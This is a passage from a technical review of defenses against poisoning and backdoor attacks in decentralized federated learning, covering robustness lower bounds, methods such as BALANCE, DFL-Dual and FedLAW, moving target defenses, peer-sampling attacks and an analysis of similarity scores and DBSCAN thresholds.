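These failures might seem to call for a better rule, but part of the error would remain under any rule. Imagine ten participants, of whom two are malicious, each reporting the number that best fits its data. Two report 1 and eight report 0. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The two participants that report 1 are honest and have rare data, and two of those that report 0 are malicious. The honest average is then 2/8 = 0.25.
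- The two participants that report 1 are malicious. The honest average is then 0.

The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer. An answer of 0.125 is off by 0.125 in both cases, and any other answer is further off in one of them. More computation or training rounds would not help, because they would not reveal who is honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm, there are problems on which its error is at least proportional to the share of attackers multiplied by the variance between honest participants' gradients. A participant's gradient is the vector that shows how its loss changes with each parameter, and therefore the direction in which its data would move the model. The bound is zero if there are no attackers or if all honest gradients are the same.

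Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, sharpened the result with a more realistic description of how honest participants differ. If $H$ is the set of honest participants, $g_i$ the gradient of participant $i$ and $g_H$ the average honest gradient, they assume that

$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert g_i - g_H \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert g_H \rVert^2 .$$

$G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best joint model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that point. Earlier work had set $B$ to zero, an assumption that fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. With $f$ attackers among $n$ participants, the error in the loss can be as large as

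$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2) f} \cdot G^2 ,$$

whatever the algorithm, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The example with ten participants fits this formula exactly. If each participant's loss is half the squared distance from its own number, then $\mu = 1$, $B = 0$ and $G^2 = 0.1875$. The formula gives 1/128, which is half the square of 0.125.

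The denominator reaches zero when the share of attackers is $1/(2 + B^2)$. At or above that share, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error. The threshold is one half, the traditional limit, when $B = 0$, one third when $B^2 = 1$, and one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. Allouah and colleagues saw a similar drop on MNIST when each of ten honest participants held images of a single digit. They tested four robust rules, including Krum, Median and TrimmedMean, each after a step that mixes every gradient with its nearest neighbors, and all four failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the participants. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the argument to methods that receive gradients only through a robust aggregation rule. The rule can return the same result for two problems with different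 solutions, so the method must get at least one of them wrong.

These proofs all concern learning with a server, but their reasoning also applies to DFL. A DFL node knows that it is honest, whereas a server does not know this about any participant. In the example, however, six of the participants that report 0 are honest under both explanations, so such a node cannot use its own honesty to determine which explanation is true. In a ring, a single malicious neighbor also supplies a third of the models a node compares, which is already the limit if $B^2 = 1$.

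The bounds apply only to a node that needs a model suited to all honest nodes' data. A node that needs a model only for data like its own can ignore nodes with different data. The bounds also depend on $G$, which is zero if one model can fit every honest node's data perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the exact optimum despite attackers, provided $B$ and the share of attackers are small enough. Honest gradients shrink toward zero together, so an attack stands out more and more as training proceeds. The researchers argue that large neural networks can usually fit all honest nodes' data perfectly, but no model can if two nodes label the same picture differently.

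### Accepting a poisoned model and excluding an honest one

A filter can mistakenly accept a poisoned model, which lets the attacker influence the average, or exclude an honest node whose data are unusual. Accuracy measured under attack combines the effects of both mistakes. Running the same filter without attackers isolates the effect of excluding honest nodes, because every model it then discards is honest.

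Fang and colleagues ran such tests on MNIST with 20 nodes, each linked to ten others. In their standard split, one digit makes up 80 percent of a node's data and the other nine share the rest. Two random images from the same node show the same digit 64 percent of the time, so these data are more uneven than a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1 and much more uneven than the data of Feng and colleagues. In a second split, each node holds only three digits. The table gives the error rate of the worst-performing honest node. The last column shows this rate after adding four malicious nodes that use an attack designed against TrimmedMean.

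| Rule | One digit dominates, no attack | Three digits per node, no attack | Three digits per node, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| TrimmedMean | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

FedAvg excludes no nodes, so it performs very well without an attack and very badly under one. Krum excludes too much, so its error is 0.46 even when every node is honest, and the attack adds only 0.06. TrimmedMean excludes little of value but does not stop this attack. The table also shows that missing classes do more harm than a dominant one. Krum and Median perform well when a node has a few examples of every digit, but not when seven digits are absent.

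Exclusion affects nodes with rare data the most. *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in server-based learning, using the example of machine fault diagnosis, where examples of faults are scarce and the few participants that have them are especially valuable. Models from these participants lie far from the main group, as poisoned models do, so rules based on similarity discard both. In DFL, exclusion also tends to be mutual because the distance between two models is the same from either side, so a node with rare data may lose its neighbors' models too.

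Jiang and colleagues propose retesting models that a filter has excluded for being too distant from the others. The participants test these models on their own data and vote on which to readmit. A learning algorithm then sets the weights of the accepted models. In their experiments on MNIST with flipped labels, the system rejected every malicious model and readmitted honest models trained on unusual data more than 90 percent of the time. It needs a central aggregator and assumes that fewer than half the participants are malicious. However, because participants vote by accuracy, those without any examples of a rare fault can't measure the benefit of a model that recognizes it, and a backdoored model that works well on ordinary data could win votes.

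### BALANCE and dual-domain clustering, which need no server

BALANCE uses a node's own model as the reference for judging others. In round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts the model of neighbor $j$ only if

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert w_i \rVert .$$

With the standard settings, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the permitted distance shrinks over training from 30 to 11 percent of the length of the node's own parameter vector. It shrinks because honest models are expected to converge. The node averages the accepted models, then gives this average and its own model equal weight.

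Attackers can't outvote this reference, however many surround the node. In the standard split, with a fifth of the nodes malicious, the highest error of any honest node stayed between 0.10 and 0.11 under seven attacks. A node training alone had an error of up to 0.29. With three digits per node, the error was at most 0.14, and backdoor attacks succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. BALANCE was the only method compared that still worked when half the nodes were malicious.

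If $\gamma$ is too large, the node accepts poisoned models, and if $\kappa$ is too large, the limit tightens so fast that the node rejects honest ones. Fang and colleagues found high error rates in both cases. The right values depend on how far apart honest models are, which a node can't measure without knowing which nodes are honest. This problem may have been milder in Fang and colleagues' experiments, which used 2,000 rounds with a low learning rate and so gave honest models little opportunity to drift apart between exchanges.

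BALANCE also lacks a theoretical guarantee for non-IID data. Its convergence proof assumes that every honest node's gradient equals the overall gradient on average, which in effect assumes IID data. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for the non-IID case. Those experiments kept the attackers in fixed positions, and Gabrielli and Tolomei's test showed how much a backdoor attack on BALANCE can gain when the attackers are better placed.

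Another defense from 2024, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, tries to find out why a model is different. Their method, DFL-Dual, compares models and also estimates the data behind them. A node using it goes through these steps:

1. It measures the distance between every pair of models it holds, including its own.
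2. For each model, it constructs artificial images that would have changed the parameters in roughly the way that training did. It then measures how much these sets of images differ and adds the result to the distance between the models.
3. For each model, it divides the others into two groups according to their combined distance from that model. It keeps the group that is more similar, on average, to its own model, and uses the distances within this group to calculate how divergent the model is.
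4. It divides all the models into two groups by divergence and averages the group that is more similar to its own model.

An honest node with unusual data may then still look plausible, while a poisoned model with parameters close to those of other models may correspond to strange data. Feng and colleagues also use clustering in their moving target defense, but they apply it to reputation scores.

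Sun and colleagues tested DFL-Dual with ten nodes, 60 percent of them malicious by default. They split the data as Fang and colleagues did, with one class at 80 percent. Under label flipping on MNIST, a convolutional network reached 96.6 percent accuracy with DFL-Dual and 50.3 percent with the best of six other methods. When attackers scaled up their models to amplify a backdoor, the ASR was 0.5 percent with DFL-Dual and at least 97 percent with every other method. On FashionMNIST with flipped labels, however, a variant of Krum that averages several models did slightly better than DFL-Dual, with 84.4 percent accuracy against 84.0.

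The other methods' ASR rose as the data became more uneven, while that of DFL-Dual stayed low. Sun and colleagues also tested DFL-Dual without the comparison of artificial images, keeping only the distance between models. Under a backdoor attack based on "A little is enough", the ASR on MNIST then rose from 0.6 to 95.8 percent. In this case the defense needed the artificial images because the models alone did not contain an obvious enough signal.

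To get this information, a node has to construct a set of images for every neighbor in every round. The technique also raises a privacy concern, because it adapts an attack that recovers private training data from gradients. Sun and colleagues changed the attack so that the images do not reveal individual examples, and they show samples in which the originals are unrecognizable. These samples are reassuring but are not proof, and a curious node could still run the original attack.

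### Learned weights and EnCAgg, which need a server

Most filters weight all accepted participants equally or by how much data they have. If the filter has removed some honest participants, certain classes may be underrepresented. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedLAW, which instead learns the weights together with the model. In each round, the server collects the participants' gradients and uses the current weights to build a trial model, which it sends to the participants. They return their losses and gradients on the trial model, and the server shifts weight toward participants whose contributions reduce the overall loss. It also caps each weight and sets all but a fixed number of them to zero.

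Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 participants, up to 40 percent of them malicious. On CIFAR10, it reached 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 62.2 percent for the best alternative, when 40 percent of participants flipped labels and one class made up 60 percent of each participant's data. The gap was smaller, 59.4 percent to 56.2 percent, when the dominant class made up 90 percent and the attackers reversed their gradients instead. Their theory is consistent with the lower bounds, because its upper bound on the error includes terms for differences between honest participants. Larger batches reduce the term for random sampling but not these.

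FedLAW could still take weight away from honest participants with difficult or rare data, along with the attackers, because its objective favors participants with low losses. The server also has to choose in advance how many participants keep any weight, which requires some idea of how many are malicious. In DFL, every node would have to do the server's work with its own neighbors, including the second exchange in each round.

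*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover honest outliers. It assumes that the server knows at least two participants to be honest. The server reduces each gradient to two dimensions, preserving as much of the variation as possible, and then looks for dense clusters, using the distance between two known honest gradients as the clustering radius. It keeps the honest cluster and, provisionally, any isolated points. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. If these points connect an isolated gradient to the cluster, a second round of clustering includes that gradient. Otherwise, the server discards it.

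EnCAgg did well against strong attacks. On CIFAR10, with 60 percent of participants malicious and using the "A little is enough" attack, it reached 80.7 percent accuracy, while no other method exceeded 20.2 percent. Without an attack it reached 81.6 percent, almost as much as plain averaging. But Zhang and colleagues do not describe dividing the MNIST or CIFAR10 data unevenly, so these figures are weak evidence about non-IID data. Recovering outliers seems to have contributed little. When they removed the artificial points in a news-recommendation task, performance fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when they removed the reduction to two dimensions.

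EnCAgg also assumes that honest gradients differ less from each other than from malicious ones, an assumption that non-IID data undermine. The server uses the known honest participants to gauge how much honest gradients can differ. A DFL node cannot do this because it has only one model known to be honest, its own, and one model is not enough to set a radius.

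## What can a moving target defense change, and why should that help?

The defenses described so far evaluate the models a node has already received. A moving target defense (MTD) also changes which models arrive, or what the node does with them, between rounds. How much this helps depends on what the attacker needs to know in advance and how the node chooses its next configuration.

### What to move, how and when

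*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) divides any moving target defense into three parts. The configuration set contains the states the system can be in, the movement function selects the next state, and the timing function determines when to switch.

For the "how", the survey requires a random movement function, so that the attacker's knowledge of the system is out of date before it can be used. For the "what", *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) calls for a configuration set too large for an attacker to prepare for every state. Ideally, successive states should also share no weaknesses. Each move adds overhead, because the system has to generate the new state, store it and migrate to it.

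Choosing when to change the system involves a compromise. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019) notes that a long interval between changes gives an attacker time to scan the system and break in, while a short one wastes resources and slows the system down even when nobody is attacking. In federated learning, the training round is the natural interval. A poisoned model causes harm when a node averages it, so a reactive node has to respond after receiving the models and before aggregating them, as in the framework of Feng and colleagues.

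Federated learning offers at least four things to move:

| What moves | Attacks that lose their target | Attacks that are unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| A node's neighbors | A plan that relies on a particular victim or a well-placed node | A poisoned model that harms any node that averages it |
| The aggregation rule | A model tuned to pass one rule | A model that passes every rule in use |
| The participants a server selects | A compromised device that must take part in every round | Enough compromised devices to appear in every selection |
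| Network addresses and ports | An outsider who intercepts or isolates a node | A participant that sends poison over its normal connection |

Feng and colleagues change the first two, the aggregation rule and the node's neighbors. Switching the rule takes almost no extra work, because the node already holds the models. Changing neighbors takes more work and is impossible in some networks. For example, a sensor can't exchange models with a node outside its radio range.

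The last column of the table matters most for poisoning. *Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* (2020) states that if one attack can cripple every configuration, moving between them adds no robustness. Its design uses configurations chosen so that each attack can cripple only one of them, a property called differential immunity. Sets of neighbors have very little differential immunity, because a model full of noise does the same harm to whichever honest node averages it. The attacker doesn't need to know which node that will be.

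### Unpredictability and selection

Research on MTD in federated learning tends to merge two mechanisms, unpredictability and selection. Unpredictability denies the attacker a stable target. In selection, a node uses ratings of other nodes to move its links away from those it suspects.

Unpredictability helps against attacks that need preparation. State override requires knowing the victim's other inputs, and the placement attacks of Gabrielli and Tolomei require a known topology that stays fixed during training. Label flipping, random noise and ordinary backdoors require neither. The attacker trains a bad model and sends it to its current neighbors, so changing those neighbors does not hinder the attack.

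Changing neighbors can give an attacker more information. Suppose that each node in a network of ten has three random neighbors per round and that links carry models both ways. A malicious node then has a 98 percent chance of receiving a model from any given honest node at least once in ten rounds. With fixed links, it would receive models from only the same three neighbors. Attacks that estimate what honest models look like, such as "A little is enough", benefit from the larger sample.

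Selection can work against an attacker who needs no preparation, but it is only as good as the ratings. Take an honest node with nine potential neighbors, three of them malicious, and suppose its test rejects 80 percent of malicious models and 20 percent of honest ones. On average it accepts 0.6 malicious and 4.8 honest models, which cuts the malicious share from 33 to 11 percent. If non-IID data weaken the test so that it rejects 60 percent of malicious models and 40 percent of honest ones, the share is 25 percent. A test that does no better than chance leaves it at 33. (These rejection rates are invented for illustration.)

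Feng and colleagues present their changing topology as a way to disrupt patterns that attackers could exploit, but their procedure selects neighbors without any random draw. It compares scores with thresholds and, in proactive mode, adds the most similar nodes if there are too few neighbors. Attackers can't see honest nodes' scores, so they still face some uncertainty, but the only deliberately random element in the framework is the choice of aggregation rule. The survey's definition of MTD requires a random movement function, so the neighbor procedure hardly counts as MTD by that standard. It is closer to BALANCE, which also decides in every round which neighbors' models to accept.

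### What random neighbors do to exposure

The effect of pure unpredictability can be calculated. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, an earlier defense from the same Zurich group that adds neighbors after a sign of attack, model a node's risk with the hypergeometric distribution. This distribution gives the number of marked items in a random draw without replacement. If $m$ of $N$ nodes are malicious and an honest node draws $d$ neighbors from the other $N-1$, the probability that exactly $k$ of them are malicious is

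$$p(k) = \frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{N-1-m}{d-k}}{\binom{N-1}{d}} ,$$

and the expected number is $dm/(N-1)$. The paper writes $2\bar e$ for the number of neighbors and calls $\bar e$ the average degree, the usual term for the average number of neighbors. The formula is correct if $\bar e$ instead means the number of links divided by the number of nodes. In a ring of ten nodes that ratio is 1, and each node has two neighbors.

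In a network of ten nodes, three of them malicious, an honest node that draws three neighbors has 84 possible draws. The expected number of malicious neighbors is $3 \cdot 3/9 = 1$.

| Malicious neighbors | Probability | Poisoned models received in ten rounds if neighbors stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20/84, or 24% | 0 |
| 1 | 45/84, or 54% | 10 |
| 2 | 18/84, or 21% | 20 |
| 3 | 1/84, or 1% | 30 |

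If the node instead draws three new neighbors in every round, the formula still applies to each round, so the expected number of poisoned models is still one per round and ten over the whole of training. Moving doesn't reduce the node's expected exposure, but it narrows the spread of the total. With fixed neighbors the total can be anywhere from 0 to 30, whereas with fresh draws it will usually be between 6 and 14.

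Redrawing neighbors each round spreads exposure to attackers more evenly, so honest nodes are unlikely to stay heavily exposed or to escape exposure entirely. With fixed neighbors, 24 percent of honest nodes never receive a model directly from an attacker, although poison can still reach them through other nodes. With redrawn neighbors, an honest node's chance of avoiding every attacker for ten rounds is $(20/84)^{10}$, or about 6 in 10 million.

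*Voyager* divides the expected number of malicious neighbors by the node's actual number of neighbors and concludes that more neighbors mean less risk. This holds only if the extra neighbors are trustworthy. If one third of the other nodes are malicious, a node with three random neighbors that adds three honest ones halves its expected malicious share, from one third to one sixth. If the extra neighbors are also random, the expected number of malicious neighbors grows in proportion to the total, so the share stays at $m/(N-1)$, one third in this example. The reduction in risk therefore comes from selecting trustworthy neighbors, and the node needs some way to identify them. *Voyager* uses the similarity between models for this, but its experiments cover only IID data, where similarity is most reliable.

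### When spreading the exposure still helps

Since random draws don't change the average exposure, they can help only if two malicious neighbors do more than twice the damage of one. Plain averaging doesn't meet this condition, because the amount of poison in the average is proportional to the number of malicious models. The total poison in the network is therefore the same whether the attackers are concentrated on a few nodes or spread over all of them. If a single poisoned model is enough to ruin a node, spreading the attackers is worse. Zeng's noise attack is close to this case, since a single noisy node defeated plain averaging.

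Robust aggregation rules have the required threshold, since they suppress a minority of malicious models but can fail completely against a majority. Suppose a rule works as long as fewer than half the models it combines are malicious. A node with three neighbors combines four models, including its own, so the rule fails if two or more neighbors are malicious, which happens in 23 percent of draws. In a fixed network, the rule would fail at the same 23 percent of honest nodes in every round. If nodes draw new neighbors each round, each honest node has a failure in about 23 percent of rounds, and 92 percent of them have at least one within ten rounds. Redrawing is better only if nodes recover between failures. Drawing six neighbors instead of three removes the problem, because three attackers can never make up half of seven models.

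*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) presents a complete method based on this calculation. In each round, every honest node requests models from $s$ random nodes and combines them with its own using a robust rule. The designer uses the hypergeometric distribution to find $\hat b$, the largest number of attackers that any honest node is likely to draw in any round, and sets the rule to withstand that many. Training converges if the rule is accurate enough and $\hat b/(s+1)$, which the paper calls the effective adversarial fraction, stays below one half.

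The number of neighbors needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10 percent malicious, 30 random neighbors were enough to give every honest node an honest majority for 200 rounds. A rough calculation still gives about a 6 percent chance that at least one honest node lacks that majority in at least one round.

Their attackers know every draw and every honest model, and can send a different poisoned model to each victim. The guarantee therefore depends on uniform draws and on honest nodes requesting models rather than accepting whatever arrives, not on secrecy. If attackers could send models unasked, they would reach every honest node in every round, and the hypergeometric model would no longer apply.

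In experiments on CIFAR10 with 20 nodes, three of them malicious, requesting six models per round gave close to 75 percent accuracy, as good as requesting all 19. On MNIST, El Mrini and colleagues also compared their method with robust rules on fixed random networks that exchanged the same number of models. Drawing new peers each round gave better results, especially when each node had few links, and the worst-performing honest node consistently did better. One would expect this from spreading exposure evenly, though faster mixing may also have contributed. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) cites several studies in which random changes of topology sped up training, a benefit unrelated to attackers.

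The method pays for sparse draws with a more cautious rule. In one MNIST experiment with 100 nodes, ten of them malicious, each node requested 15 models. The average draw contained only 1.5 malicious ones, but the rule had to withstand seven. Such a rule suppresses much more honest information than necessary, which is costly when honest nodes hold different data. The error bound contains a term, proportional to

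$$\frac{\hat b + 1}{s + 1}\, G^2 ,$$

that does not shrink with further training. $G$ again limits how much honest gradients disagree. The fraction is 0.5 in this experiment and would be 0.11 if every node requested all 99 models, so the sparse version tolerates non-IID data less well in theory. The main experiments used fairly even data, with α = 1 on MNIST and α = 10 on CIFAR10. El Mrini and colleagues report that the method also held up on CIFAR10 at α = 0.5.

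Fresh draws also deny the attacker a stable target. Gabrielli and Tolomei showed that in a fixed network, a few well-placed attackers can do far more harm than randomly placed ones. If all nodes draw their neighbors uniformly in every round, no position, such as the center of a star, gives an attacker a lasting advantage. A designer who uses a fixed network and does not know where the attackers are would have to assume that they might all surround the same node.

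### Attackers can bias the draw

This assumes that nodes draw their peers uniformly at random. In a network of ten, each node can keep a complete list of the others. In a large or open network, nodes usually learn about each other by exchanging partial lists, a procedure called random peer sampling, and attackers can flood these lists with their own identifiers. Honest nodes then draw attackers far more often than the attackers' share of the network justifies, or a victim ends up with only attackers as peers.

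*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing protections against flooding do not suit machine learning. They were designed for spreading messages, where a message only has to get through eventually, and they limit the share of attackers only on average over many rounds. A robust aggregation rule needs the limit to hold in every round, because a single round above it lets poisoned models in, and honest nodes then pass the damage on to their neighbors.

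In GRANITE, each node stores every identifier it has encountered, so an attacker gains less and less by repeating the same few identifiers. The node also estimates the current share of attackers among its neighbors and adjusts its aggregation rule to match. Training still converged with up to 30 percent malicious nodes, in networks up to nine times sparser than the theory behind the rule requires.

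Patient attackers remain a problem for peer sampling. In experiments in *Hopper* (2026), malicious nodes behaved correctly for 10,000 rounds and then attacked. The earlier protocols tested did not return to uniform sampling within the next 10,000 rounds because the nodes' stored history had become outdated. A defense that relies on random neighbors therefore has to protect neighbor selection as well as the models.

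### Three other uses in federated learning

Outside the two Zurich defenses, researchers have applied MTD to federated learning against rather different threats. *Augmented Dual-Shuffle-based Moving Target Defense to Ensure CIA-triad in Federated Learning* (2022, presented at a 2021 conference) addresses poisoning and backdoors as well as model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private data from a model. ("CIA" stands for confidentiality, integrity and availability.) The method combines the two mechanisms. It shuffles models to conceal which participant each came from, and shuffles participants to remove malicious ones, which requires deciding who is malicious. It was designed for learning with a server, and a DFL node can't choose who takes part the way a server can.

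*Mitigating communications threats in decentralized federated learning through moving target defense* (Martínez Beltrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the second system, which has no aggregation server but does not address poisoning. It protects the connections between nodes, mainly against eavesdropping, interception, network mapping, and eclipse attacks, which cut a node off from the others and take over its communication. Each node encrypts its traffic, picks a random subset of the other participants as neighbors in every round, and regularly changes its IP address and port. Before each change, it sends its neighbors the new details in an encrypted message.

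This defense adds unpredictability without selection, and it works only against outsiders. A malicious participant also receives the notice, so it can encrypt its poisoned model and send it to the right address. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues attribute the protection against eavesdropping to encryption alone and say that MTD hinders the other three threats. Their system also keeps a central controller that authenticates nodes and manages their keys.

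They tested it on MNIST with eight small physical computers and with 50 virtual nodes. The figures are averages per participant:

| Configuration | F1-score, 8 / 50 nodes | CPU use, 8 / 50 nodes | Traffic, 8 / 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security, no attack | 97.0% / 98.9% | 54.4% / 62.4% | 110.1 / 429.9 MB |
| Encryption | 94.0% / 95.5% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 185.1 / 448.4 MB |
| Encryption and MTD | 92.5% / 93.8% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 226.0 / 480.8 MB |

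Adding MTD to encryption lowered the F1-score by about 1.5 points and raised CPU use by about 2 points. Traffic rose by 22 percent on the physical devices and 7 percent on the virtual ones. These are useful estimates of MTD's downsides, but they are of little help in judging how well it protects the system. The researchers ran an eclipse attack only against the secured system, so they had no measure of the damage that the defense prevented.

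*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against poisoning in a mobile network where base stations and a cloud server aggregate the models. An attacker who takes over a device has to send it commands, so a neural network monitors each device's traffic, instead of its model parameters, and predicts whether the device is about to send a poisoned model. A second learning system then chooses the participants for the next round. It gets no reward if it includes a device whose predicted probability of being malicious is 75 percent or more. Otherwise, it gets more reward for lower loss and faster results.

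The simulation had ten devices in moving vehicles that jointly learned to detect denial-of-service attacks, with two to four devices compromised at a time. In the main attack, compromised devices sent models that pushed the shared one toward −10 times its current parameters. The comparison included a version that excluded random devices, which separates unpredictability from selection better than any other experiment described here:

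| Defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | rises from 75% to 92% |
| Attack, no defense | falls from 15% to 5% |
| Attack, two random devices excluded per round | up to 57% |
| Attack, devices excluded by prediction | up to 88% |

Random exclusion helped, even though it leaves the expected share of malicious participants unchanged. The gain presumably came from rounds that happened to exclude most of the attackers. Excluding four random devices did worse than excluding two, which Kianpisheh and colleagues attribute to the loss of more honest models. Prediction added another 31 points and removed 92 to 96 percent of malicious models.

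That removal rate is surprisingly high, given that the traffic predictor on its own missed 27 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 24 percent of normal traffic. The second learning system may have compensated for these errors, since it was also rewarded for low loss. Under the "A little is enough" attack, the defense still removed 87 to 94 percent of malicious models, but accuracy reached only 86 percent. The attack did so little damage in this setting that the undefended system performed comparably to the attack-free one.

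Network traffic has an advantage as a warning sign when data are non-IID, because an honest device with unusual data need not have unusual traffic. But the method can detect only attackers who break into devices over the network. It misses owners who poison the model from their own devices, because their traffic shows no break-in.

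## How does a node judge the models it receives?

A node has to rate the models it receives so that it can move its links toward honest neighbors. In the framework of Feng and colleagues, a received model's reputation score combines its similarity to the node's own model with its loss on local data held out from training. Every node computes its own scores, so the same neighbor can score well at one node and badly at another.

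### What similarity and loss catch and miss

Similarity compares parameters without running the model. It easily exposes the noise attack but can miss label flipping when data are non-IID.

The node measures the loss by running the received model on its held-out images. The loss for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, and the node averages this over all the images. A model that assigns each of ten digits the same probability has a loss of 2.3. A model trained on flipped labels usually has a high loss, even if its parameters look ordinary.

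However, the loss reflects a model's performance only on the kinds of data that the node holds. Suppose a poisoned model works normally except that it mistakes 8s for 3s and gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.7 percent. Each 8 has a loss of about 5. If 8s make up 10 percent of the node's held-out images, the average loss rises by about 0.5, which is easy to notice. If they make up 1 percent, it rises by only 0.05. At α = 0.5, a typical node has about two classes this rare, and an attack on one of them would hardly affect the scores the node gives.

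An honest neighbor can produce the same numbers. If its training data contains almost no 8s, its model may also give them a very low probability. At a node where 8s make up 30 percent of the images, this would add about 1.5 to the loss. The node cannot tell from the loss whether the neighbor mislabeled its 8s or had almost none.

Backdoors tend to pass both tests, because the held-out images contain no trigger and the parameters change little. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) proposes testing received models with private, random probes, which an attacker cannot prepare for. The 2024 framework has no comparable test.

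### Cosine similarity or Euclidean distance?

The 2024 paper's text defines similarity between models as cosine similarity, but its algorithm computes Euclidean distance. Similar models have a high cosine similarity but a small Euclidean distance.

The code in Zeng's thesis resolves this by converting the distance into a similarity score. For a node's own model $a$ and a received model $b$, each with $L$ layers, the score is

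$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( 1 - \frac{\lVert a_l - b_l \rVert}{\lVert a_l \rVert + \lVert b_l \rVert} \right).$$

The distance between two vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for identical models. Unlike cosine similarity, it also falls when two layers point the same way but differ in length:

| Received layer, compared with the node's own | Cosine similarity | Zeng's score |
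|---|---|---|
| Same direction, twice as long | 1 | 0.67 |
| Same direction, ten times as long | 1 | 0.18 |
| Perpendicular, same length | 0 | 0.29 |
| Opposite direction, same length | −1 | 0 |
| Own layer plus perpendicular noise three times as long | 0.32 | 0.28 |

An attacker who scales up a model to dominate the average would therefore get a low score from Zeng's formula but a perfect one from cosine similarity.

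Averaging over layers gives small layers as much influence as large ones. The code goes through the parameters block by block, and PyTorch, the software library it uses, normally stores a layer's weights and biases as separate blocks. In the digit network, the ten biases of the output layer therefore count as much as the 200,704 weights of the first layer. Unequal class proportions directly affect those ten biases, so averaging this way may make honest nodes with different data look less alike than comparing whole models would.

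Zeng chose distance after a test with ten nodes, three of which flipped labels. The distances separated honest from malicious models more clearly than the cosine similarities did. Other members of the same Zurich group made the opposite choice for Sentinel, an earlier defense, and also cited an advantage over the alternative. When two vectors have the same length, the measures contain the same information, because

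$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(a,b)}{2}} .$$

The formula widens the gaps between high cosine similarities and narrows the gaps between lower ones. Similarities of 0.99 and 0.95 become scores of 0.93 and 0.84, but 0.59 and 0.54 become 0.55 and 0.52. This affects detection because the framework looks for gaps of a fixed size between scores.

### How DBSCAN turns scores into a threshold

The framework derives its thresholds from the scores with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise), because fixed thresholds suit non-IID data poorly. DBSCAN has two settings, a distance called eps and a minimum number of points. A point is dense if at least that many points, including itself, lie within eps of it. The algorithm joins dense points that lie within eps of each other into clusters and treats isolated points as outliers.

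Zeng sets eps to 0.1 and the minimum to 1. Every score then counts as dense on its own, so there are no outliers. Because each score is a single number, the algorithm is equivalent to sorting the scores and starting a new group wherever the gap to the next score is more than 0.1.

The node applies this rule to the similarity scores and the losses separately. If either list contains more than one group, the node concludes that it is under attack. In reactive mode, this triggers the defense. The node then calculates a threshold for each list that has split. If $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the groups in a list, the threshold is

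$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} \left( \max_k \min C_k + \min_k \max C_k \right),$$

the mean of the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound of any group. With two groups, this is the middle of the gap between them. A neighbor fails if its similarity is below the similarity threshold, or if its loss is above both the loss threshold and the node's own loss.

Suppose the losses are 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 2.10 and 2.15. The only gap above 0.1 lies between 0.50 and 2.10, so there are two groups. The groups' highest lower bound is 2.10 and their lowest upper bound is 0.50, so the threshold is the midpoint, 1.30. The models with losses of 2.10 and 2.15 fail, and the other four pass. The method should work this way, without anyone choosing the threshold in advance.

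Now suppose that all the nodes are honest and the losses are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75. Both gaps exceed 0.1, so each loss forms its own group and the defense starts even though there is no attacker. The highest lower bound is 0.75 and the lowest upper bound is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.575, halfway between them. If the node's own loss is 0.40, it rejects the honest model with a loss of 0.75.

The formula uses only the two outermost groups, so when there are three or more, the threshold can also fall inside a middle group and separate models with almost the same score. For example, if the losses are 0.30, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.60, so the model with a loss of 0.58 passes and the one with 0.62 fails.

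The opposite mistake occurs when honest scores fill the gap between the other honest scores and a malicious one. Losses of 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66 and 0.75 form a single group because no two neighboring losses differ by more than 0.1. If the model with the loss of 0.75 is malicious, the node will not detect it.

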